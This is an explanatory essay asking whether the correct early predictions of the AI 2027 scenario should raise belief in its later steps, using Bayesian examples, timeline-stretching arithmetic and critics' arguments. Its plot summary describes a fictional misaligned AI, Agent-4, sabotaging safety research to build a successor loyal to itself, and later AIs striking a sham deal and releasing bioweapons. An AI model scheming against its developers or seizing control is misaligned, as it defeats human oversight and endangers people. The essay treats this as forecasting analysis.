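# When a detailed AI scenario's early predictions come true: what that says about its later steps

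## Detailed AI scenarios and the question their early accuracy raises

An AI scenario is a story about how artificial intelligence might develop, told as a connected series of dated events. It starts from the present and sometimes continues until machines outperform people at every intellectual task. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published on 3 April 2025. Its opening chapters cover 2025 and 2026 and are mostly about software that writes code. In one of its two endings, an AI system kills nearly everyone in 2030.

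By December 2026, almost all of the period covered by the opening chapters has passed, and several people have graded them against events. If a scenario's first chapters come true, should a reader believe its last chapter more than before, and by how much? In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, a version of this question. Collier had reread a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo, found it uncomfortably accurate, and asked how much that should count towards his being right in general. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

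### What happens in AI 2027

Five people share the byline. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In mid-2025, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision) impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and develops its models to do AI research. By early 2026, the models make its progress on algorithms 50% faster, so a week of research with AI yields what a week and a half would yield without it. This factor of 1.5 is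 the research uplift. It covers only better algorithms, which by the scenario's estimate account for about half of all AI progress, while more computing power accounts for the rest. China's government begins bringing its AI companies together in mid-2026, and by the end of that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

Better AI then does more of the AI research, which produces still better AI. This feedback loop leads to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability.

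| Date in the story | Step | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top human experts at building and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder: it does any coding task the best engineer can, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
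| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

Meanwhile China has stolen Agent-2 and stays about two months behind, so OpenBrain's managers feel they cannot stop. Agent-4 is misaligned: its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but OpenBrain could check its honesty in only a few areas. Agent-4 sabotages safety research so that it can build a successor loyal to itself. The safety team catches it but has only circumstantial evidence. Someone leaks the team's memo to *The New York Times* in October 2027. The story then splits according to how a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

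In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives by December 2027. The successor systems win the trust of officials, run a fast-growing robot economy, and strike a sham peace deal with their equally misaligned Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030, the AI that results from this deal releases biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four against continuing. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and return to models that reason in readable English, and by April 2028 they have a superintelligence that follows human orders. A small group of executives and officials controls it.

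The team wrote the race ending first. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that they added the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would require and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in a few months, but could not produce one that seemed realistic. They do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan; they think its technical assumptions are optimistic.

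### How the authors wrote it, and what they claimed for it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and continued this way until they reached an ending. They threw out the draft and started over several times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than a hundred people.

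Kokotajlo had used the method before, in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The story runs year by year from crude chatbots to working AI assistants, with a chip battle between the United States and China along the way. He expected reality to diverge from it quickly, but readers have since judged much of it accurate. He wrote 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that assumption, and repeated the process for later years. A late chapter in such a story is a guess about what would follow *if* every earlier chapter were true, and its author can think the guess is good while thinking the whole sequence is improbable.

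Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He said they wrote down what they thought most likely on the large matters, such as whether AI ends up misaligned and how far governments get involved, but thought many of the specifics unlikely even as they wrote them. For instance, they had to give the AI some particular goals, and Lifland recalled giving the ones they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

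The team also did not always pick the most likely event at each step. Lifland explained that if some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that always follows the most likely outcome for the month will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%, if the months are independent. Always choosing the most likely outcome can therefore make a scenario too calm, and Lifland thought the team had probably erred in that direction.

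The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI of this power to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of its having arrived, were later. This can happen when the possible dates stretch far into the future, because a forecaster can give 2027 more probability than any other year and still think a later date is more likely than not. Alexander reported in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, while others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 partly because moving the story would have been a lot of work. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures they considered.

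Kokotajlo and colleagues also become less confident as the story goes on. They describe the chapters up to the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows", because for those years they could extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. From 2027 those trends are no longer straight, because AI in the scenario speeds up the research behind them, and they say the climb from research engineer to superintelligence could go up to five times slower or faster than they depict. By the autumn of 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page explains that the team's tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".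 Readers who assume that a claim about 2030 is as reliable as a correct prediction about 2026 are assuming something the forecasters disclaimed.

### Scenarios and probability forecasts

Most serious forecasting instead uses probability forecasts, which state the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, because a writer who tells a whole story is certain to get many things wrong. He regards stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Filling in the steps can show that a possibility is more coherent than expected, or that it has gaps nobody can fix. It also gives people who disagree something more definite to argue about than a phrase like "fast takeoff".

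*AI 2027* predicts early on that agents in mid-2025 will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The prediction is usefully specific, but it has no probability attached, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 55% would have been unsurprising or a major surprise. If *AI 2027* had given a 70% chance that some agent would reach 65% by the end of August 2025, a grader could group that prediction with its other 70% forecasts and check whether about seven in ten came true.

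*AI 2027* combines a narrative with research supplements that contain probability distributions, and Lifland told Filan that the link between the two varies. The computing-power forecasts were made early and went more or less directly into the story. The forecasts of when superhuman coders arrive, and how fast AI advances afterwards, were made late and served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning, although they did affect the spacing of the milestones. An event in the story can therefore come true without being much evidence of how good the distributions were.

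### What a confirmed prediction does to belief

Probability theory gives a standard account of how evidence should change belief. A person's credence in a claim is the probability, from 0 to 1, that they assign to it. The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true.

Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.1 that the couple next door are about to sell their house. One morning she sees a painter's van outside. People about to sell often repaint, so she puts the chance of painters this month at 0.6 if they are selling. People who are staying repaint as well, though less often: say 0.2. Bayes' rule gives her new credence in the claim H after evidence E:

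P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The numerator is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The denominator is the overall chance of seeing painters, whether or not the couple are selling, which is 0.06 + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24. Her credence should therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of the observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if a rival view is right. Here it is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Anna's odds on a sale began at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 makes them 3 to 9, which is a probability of 0.25, as before. If she had instead seen the couple put their bins out on collection day, the ratio would be 1, because they would do that whether or not they were selling. Her credence should then stay where it was, even if somebody had confidently and correctly predicted that the bins would be put out.

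A correct prediction is evidence for a scenario only to the extent that a rival view made it less likely. Better coding agents in 2026 support an intelligence explosion only if people who expected no explosion also expected worse agents. Finding out whether they did requires looking at what those people expected, because comparing the scenario with the news can't show this.

The starting credence matters too, so two people who agree on every likelihood ratio can still reach different conclusions. If Anna had begun at 0.01, the same van would have raised her credence only to about 0.03. Much of the exchange between Kokotajlo and Collier is about this starting point. Collier thinks that the further a prediction departs from anything in human history, the more scepticism it deserves, and that at almost any moment in the past it would have been correct to bet against living through an industrial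 revolution. Kokotajlo accepts that improbable claims need more evidence and that each layer of speculation lowers a story's probability, but he thinks people misjudge which claims are improbable. He cites economists who treat growth above 10% a year as impossible, although growth rates have risen over the long run.

### Four things that early hits might support

Suppose Anna had first heard of the sale from another neighbour, Ben, who said that painters would come in April, a sign would go up in May, and the couple would be living in Portugal by September. If the painters do come in April, what should she believe more strongly?

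She might think a move to Portugal more likely. The counterparts in *AI 2027* are the later events, such as Agent-4's sabotage, the committee's vote or the deaths in 2030. Or she might conclude only that the couple are selling, which is Ben's general explanation and would be just as true if they were moving to the next street. Its counterpart for AI is the worldview behind the story, in which more computing power and training turn chatbots into agents, agents into researchers, and researchers into something that improves itself. A reader can come to trust that worldview and still think the bioweapon unlikely, along with the particular goals that Lifland thought 10% or 20% likely.

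Anna might also decide that Ben is well informed. Collier was mostly asking about this kind of inference, since the correct predictions came from the 2021 essay, a separate work by Kokotajlo. Forecasting skill carries over only if the new task resembles the old one, and Kokotajlo is unsure how closely it does. *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than the essay did, but it includes more technological transitions, some of them to entirely new AI designs. He also said he "kind of got lucky" in matching events to exact years.

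If the painters had come late, in June, Anna could reasonably have grown more confident of a sale but less confident that it would happen in September. An AI scenario can likewise predict the right events but the wrong dates, and a grader who marks a late event simply true or false doesn't record that difference.

People give three main answers to this question. Some think that those whose worldview led them to expect roughly what happened in 2025 and 2026 deserve more credence about what comes next. Others reply that the early hits are little evidence about the later steps, because many rival views implied the same early steps and the later ones depend on processes that nobody has yet observed from start to finish. Still others think a scenario shouldn't be graded on whether its predictions come true, because its purpose is to prepare people for futures that may never happen.

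## The case for raising belief in the later steps

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland give several reasons why the events of 2025 and 2026 bear on what comes next. They think the same few causes drive events in both the early and late chapters of *AI 2027*, so checking the early predictions also tests the later ones. Kokotajlo has also made good predictions about AI in the past. They also think writing out a future in detail exposes mistakes that an abstract forecast would hide.

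### One cause behind the early and late steps

The scenario grew out of a view that Kokotajlo held in 2024. As Lifland described it to Filan, Kokotajlo thought language models were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, which means working through tasks with many steps, noticing mistakes and changing approach when one fails. He thought companies had done little training aimed at that skill, and that increasing it by a few factors of ten might be enough to start the feedback loop in the story.

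On this account, the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 are early products of the process that later yields superintelligence. The agents improved as companies spent heavily on training them. If they had still lost track of their tasks after half an hour despite that spending, the view would have looked wrong, and so would the chapters set in 2027.

Lifland makes a related argument about dates. He thinks the time until AI fully automates coding is correlated with the time from then until superintelligence, because both depend on how much ability a given amount of computing power and algorithmic progress produces. If full coding automation comes soon, it will have taken relatively little of both, and getting from there to superintelligence probably will too.

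Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose Anna thinks AI ability is equally likely to be easy or hard to produce. If it is easy, she gives full coding automation a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and superintelligence a 50% chance of following within a year of automation. If it is hard, she puts those chances at 20% and 10%. Her overall chance that superintelligence follows within a year of automation is therefore 30%. If automation arrives by the end of 2027, Bayes' rule raises her credence in "easy" from 50% to 75%, and the 30% rises to 40%. If it doesn't, the 30% falls to about 23%. Anyone who accepts Lifland's argument must therefore also treat delays in the early steps as evidence against a fast explosion.

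Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, doubted that the early steps can distinguish between competing views so well. He argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier predict much the same events until AI is already very strong. Lifland replied in the comments that evidence will separate the two views before then, but that people will have to interpret it carefully and run experiments to gather more. He worried that people won't change their minds unless the evidence is obvious and conclusive.

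Newman also noted that research uplift, the quantity most directly tied to an intelligence explosion, had scored only 17% in the team's own grading of 2025. Kokotajlo answered that the team had since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so the whole trend line sits lower than they had drawn it, but he said its slope is about what they expected. If he is right about the slope, the causal account still holds, but progress toward the explosion starts from a lower point. Lifland conceded that nobody can observe uplift directly and called the team's figure an educated guess. Kokotajlo pointed instead to the revenue of the leading AI companies, which by then had passed the scenario's figures and which he considers a fairly direct sign of real ability.

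One part of the later story depends very little on early data. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland expects each doubling of the horizon to take less effort than the last, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its horizon. He told Filan that this belief hardly depends on the past data, and that fitting it to them felt a bit like cheating, though he gave the fit some weight. Encouraging early data can't raise this belief much if disappointing data would not have lowered it much.

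### Kokotajlo's record

Scott Alexander introduced *AI 2027* to readers of Astral Codex Ten by describing Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and announcing, "He got it all right." He then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the essay predicted. AI became good at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Still, Alexander thought that someone who didn't check the date could mistake the essay for a garbled but reasonable history of the years since. Collier's similar verdict counts for more, because Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and Collier found its second half implausible.

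Kokotajlo's record bears on the later steps mainly because of how he made his predictions. He told Collier that he looked at the technology already available and asked what the obvious next step was. Developers could train text-predicting models to generate text, which would give them chatbots. A chatbot could write notes to itself while working out an answer, and several models could call on one another and review each other's work. *AI 2027* continues the same chain of reasoning. Kokotajlo also compared his record with other people's, saying that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". He granted, however, that some people at the AI companies had expected human-level AI too early.

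In *What 2026 looks like*, Daniel Kokotajlo said that anyone who counted its errors against his judgment should produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021. That is reasonable, since a vaguer forecast has fewer ways to be wrong.

Some of the essay's successes, however, are less impressive than they first appear. Kokotajlo correctly expected capable agents in 2025, but he thought developers would get them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead. A grader who simply marks "agents in 2025" as correct also gives credit to his causal account, which was partly wrong and is the part that is supposed to carry over to later steps.

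The misses may also have a pattern. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and Collier suggested that people with Kokotajlo's views tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo rejected this, saying that he had predicted self-driving cars would not arrive and that, if anything, he had underestimated how quickly people would take up AI. The disagreement matters because the late chapters of *AI 2027* depend heavily on factories and robots, but the essay made too few predictions about the physical world to settle it.

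### What writing the story out adds

Early correct predictions multiply a reader's starting odds, and Kokotajlo thinks that writing a scenario can change those starting odds by showing whether a possibility is coherent. In the 2021 essay he complained that most authors work backwards, choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, which hides any step that doesn't follow from the one before. He told Collier that writing can also raise questions nobody had asked. He began to wonder how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings only when his story reached the years when people would be asking them.

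The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* extends the idea to proposals for governing AI. It argues that many of these proposals run into trouble as soon as someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The team had the same trouble with its own slowdown ending.

This argument is just as strong before any prediction comes due, so a reader who already accepts it shouldn't count it again when one does. It also depends on the writer's ability to notice holes in the scenario. Kokotajlo's chapter on 2026 features AI companions that play video games with their users, and in 2021 he saw no problem with that. He later realised that processing the video is very expensive and would bring in little revenue, and told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side.

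### Stretching the calendar

If a scenario is coming true more slowly than its authors wrote it, what should happen to the remaining dates? A footnote in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a four-step method:

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or veering off in another direction. If they are roughly on track, estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario.
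4. Make the rest of the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

The speed from step 3 is the pace multiplier. For 2025 the team put it at about 0.65, an average over several categories of measurable prediction. Step 4 is then a division:

new date = start + (date in the scenario − start) / pace multiplier

The story starts in April 2025, and its takeoff, the climb from full coding automation to superintelligence, occupies 2027. The takeoff therefore begins about 21 months into the story and ends about 33 months in. At 0.65 times the story's pace, those become about 32 months (21 / 0.65) and 51 months (33 / 0.65), so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, about a year and a half instead of one year.

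The projected takeoff date depends somewhat on the choice of average. The team's main averages ran from 0.58 to 0.66, and averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 0.75. With 0.58 the takeoff starts around April 2028, and with 0.75 around August 2027.

The AI Futures Project then adjusted the dates for slower growth. The multiplier comes from a year in which AI companies were expanding their computing power and research staff extremely fast, and Lifland doesn't think they can keep that up into the 2030s. The team therefore set its forecasting model to reproduce the stretched dates if this growth continued, then added the expected slowdown. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, starting about half a year later and ending about a year later than before. The model leaves out AI's help in designing better hardware, which would shorten the takeoff.

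All of this assumes that the same steps will occur in the same order. Suppose Ben, the neighbour who predicted the move to Portugal, made his forecast at the start of March. He expected the painters at the start of April, but they came at the start of June. They took three months to arrive instead of one, so his pace multiplier is a third. He expected the couple to be in Portugal by the start of September, six months after his forecast. Stretching those six months by the same factor gives eighteen months, or the start of September the following year. The calculation gives this date even if the couple have never thought of moving to Portugal.

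Step 3 offers some protection, because a forecaster can notice when events depart from the scenario. But stretching the timeline makes it harder to tell a missing step from a late one. In *AI 2027*, China's government starts bringing its AI companies together in mid-2026, about 15 months into the story. A pace multiplier of 0.65 moves that to roughly March 2027, and until then a defender of the scenario can say the step isn't due yet. For steps with no precursor in the early chapters, such as Agent-4's plot against its developers, the multiplier gives no information about whether they will happen.

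Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced stretching as an additional forecasting method and compared its results with what they already believed. In February 2026 it gave a takeoff starting in mid-2028 and lasting two years. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was later, in 2029, but he expected takeoff to last one year. Lifland's median for coding automation was in the early 2030s.

### How the authors' own forecasts moved

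Those medians had been moving for a year. The table gives two milestones because the authors changed which one they emphasised. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
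|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

During 2025, while the scenario's first predictions were coming true, both authors moved their dates later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) attributes Lifland's first shift to corrections in the team's forecasting model and to a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers. Kokotajlo cited better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected.

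Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found a reasonable case that full automation of AI research by 2033 had become more likely during 2025, because METR's trend had become more trustworthy. But it also found that automation before 2028 had become less likely, because progress had not been unusually fast.

The dates moved earlier again in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's revised tests and several new models led Kokotajlo to lower his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to lower his from 5.5 to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. The update cites the 65% pace, which implied an automated coder in 2028, as only one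 of several supporting points.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had been the most conservative contributor to the timelines research behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasters expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay superhuman coders until 2032. In April 2026, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved that forecast up to 2031, largely because events had begun to resemble the story. For example, the Pentagon had contracted with a leading AI company, and Anthropic had withheld from the public a model that became very good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. *AI 2027 Update* concluded that later parts of the story had become more likely, except for China's major role, which seemed less likely because there had been so little news from there.

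This testimony is useful because it comes from people who started out sceptical, and their views changed only modestly. Some of the matches are loose, though. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the US defense secretary designated the whole of Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over its contract, and a judge blocked the designation.

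By August the team had three model-based ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated METR's time horizons, AI company revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes the excess about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

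The three methods gave similar dates, which agreed fairly well with the date from stretching the scenario's timeline. The team now estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and at 75% an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging. It would be more encouraging if the methods were independent, but the three extrapolations feed into one model, and Kokotajlo, who was also the scenario's lead author, supplied his own estimates for each. Lifland and colleagues still disagreed widely about the date. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070. All three forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

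In his final adjustment, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder one month earlier because of the scenario's pace, which shows how much he thought that pace added to the other evidence. He and his colleagues made a much larger change in November, mainly because of new METR estimates of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027.

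## The case that early accuracy says little about the later steps

Steve Newman is almost certain that AI will transform the world within a few decades. But in his 2026 essay on whether *AI 2027* was coming true, he argued that progress so far doesn't mean the rest will arrive on schedule. He contrasted the expectation of an intelligence explosion with a view he called "it's complicated", in which AI keeps improving, but its effects are held back by skills that are hard to test and the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations. Newman originally wrote that the two views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and cheaper.

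Lifland pointed out that Newman spent much of his own essay looking at current events for evidence of which view was right, and Newman agreed that he had overstated the point. He changed the sentence to say that the predictions do not diverge "much", and said that even this might be inadequate. The weaker claim still supports his case, because if the two views differ only slightly about 2026, that year's events can provide only weak evidence for one over the other.

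Kokotajlo offers company revenue as evidence of real ability, but the same revenue can also support the other side. Newman found the roughly $60 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together brought in astonishing for such a young technology, but very low for AI as capable as its test scores implied. This suggested to him that businesses were finding the AI hard to use.

The overlap between forecasts may extend into 2027. In November 2026, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Yet Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both happen,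 Erdil will have no reason to move towards Kokotajlo's view.

### Predictions made a few months ahead

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that *AI 2027*'s predictions for August had come true about a month late. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 85% in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. A commenter replied that the predictions had come out only months earlier, when few people found them radical, and that even a "hardcore skeptic" would probably not have been much further off.

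Some arithmetic supports the commenter. When *AI 2027* appeared, the best comparable score was about 70%. Someone who expected progress at about half the scenario's rate might have predicted 78% and missed by four points, while the scenario missed by three.

Another commenter, who volunteered as the skeptic, had technical expectations that did not differ much from the scenario's until the start of 2027, when Agent-2 arrives and AI research no longer strictly needs human input. The commenter considered that a jump rather than an extrapolation, and mostly expected it not to happen.

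The post's author replied that nobody seemed to have published rival forecasts of the same test scores, and wished that someone would write a slower scenario running through 2028. Without such forecasts, nobody can show that the scenario's authors did better than a skeptic would have done. But the commenter's claim that a skeptic would have done about as well is also a guess, made after seeing the results.

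### An ordinary story followed by a break

One reader of Newman's essay complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which things carry on more or less normally until early 2027 and another in which AI leaps from doing well on benchmarks to taking over most white-collar work. The reader saw no reason why the first should imply the second, because people's jobs are full of tedious, awkward tasks that AI shows no sign of mastering. The reader also argued that mass unemployment would bring unrest and a popular demand to shut down the AI companies, and so found it unbelievable that people in the slowdown ending lose their jobs and calmly accept welfare payments.

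Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen dispute that there is a break. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which they wrote with some of their critics, they describe progress as continuous but expect it to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. The reader can still object without assuming a sudden break, because the trends behind the early chapters could continue for years without ever starting the feedback loop.

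Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, applied the same reasoning to a later step. The post responded to the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which relied on METR's estimate that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argued that even if AI is speeding up research, this is evidence only that AI can automate AI research. The forecasters model the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AGI as another milestone of AI research. People who expect slow progress usually think this step will instead depend on things outside AI companies, such as collecting data in other fields. A speed-up inside one company can't show whether they are right.

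If so, Lifland's argument that early coding automation makes a fast takeoff more likely is also weaker, because it assumes that computing power and better algorithms are enough to produce both. Tadepalli finds an outside bottleneck plausible but admits not having thought about it enough to argue for it.

The LessWrong skeptic doubted that AI would take over AI research in 2027, whereas Tadepalli's first objection applies even if it does. They are different people, so neither has abandoned an earlier objection. But a skeptic who responded to each correct prediction by doubting the next step would need to explain why the earlier steps had happened.

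### Institutions and the pace of change

The most developed rival account, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), came out twelve days after *AI 2027*. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a new species. They restated their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They argue that a long chain of causes separates an advance in AI from its effects on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. They also argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

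A scenario could predict every new model correctly and still be wrong about how those models affect the world. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded on a podcast. They think social effects are harder to predict. Most observers did not foresee the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users, while a widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation never came. The early successes of *AI 2027* are mostly technical, but many of its later steps depend on what officials, companies and the public decide.

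The scenario includes a way around slow institutions. The blogger dkalish notes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the United States and China set up special economic zones free of some of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But the zones are also a late political step, and the accuracy of the early chapters doesn't show whether governments would create them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's near-term expectations were close to those of the scenario's authors. In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. In the joint essay that followed, both camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI, and that by 2027 or 2028 it might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor read less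 into such scores than the scenario's authors do. They don't think a superhuman result on a test of fixing software bugs shows that AI can start replacing software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

They apply the same rule to bad news. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, they warned that anyone who had moved towards their view as a result might not understand it. This is consistent, but a view is hard to test if neither strong nor weak models can count against it. They do say that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI.

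In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. This could provide the kind of evidence Lifland hopes for, because anyone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 should expect agents to pass soon.

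### Gary Marcus's longshots

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the scenario's prediction of unreliable AI agents in mid-2025, but called almost everything after it "a house of improbable longshots". As an illustration, he assumed that eight such events must happen for the scenario to come true, and that they are independent and each have a 5% chance, which he thought generous. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

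If the events really were independent, early accuracy would be no evidence about the later steps. If the first of the eight came true, the chance of the whole sequence would rise twentyfold because one fewer event would remain, but each remaining event would still have a 5% chance. Kokotajlo and Lifland think instead that a few shared causes drive all the steps. Suppose the first event has a 5% chance, and each later one has a 70% chance once the events before it have happened. The chance of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.4%, roughly a hundred million times Marcus's figure. Once the first event happens, the chance of all eight rises to about 8%.

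Marcus assumed independence only for simplicity. His better argument was that *AI 2027* presents a series of ever stronger systems but barely explains how anyone builds them. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on synthetic data, which is generated by AI. Companies had used synthetic data successfully in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. Marcus pointed out that nobody knew how to produce it for questions such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

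Later events have weakened some of Marcus's criticism. He thought systems like Agent-1 would probably remain demonstrations for years while developers debugged them, but by November 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of a large speed-up in Anthropic's progress. His narrower doubt, that agents would be great at AI research by the end of 2025, has held up better. The scenario's own authors judged that research uplift was well behind schedule at that date.

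Marcus later claimed too early that he had been proved right. When Kokotajlo moved his forecasts to later dates, Marcus announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". He cited Kokotajlo as now agreeing that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo returned to 2027 in the November 2026 forecast, so Marcus can no longer cite him in support, though this doesn't prove Marcus wrong about AGI.

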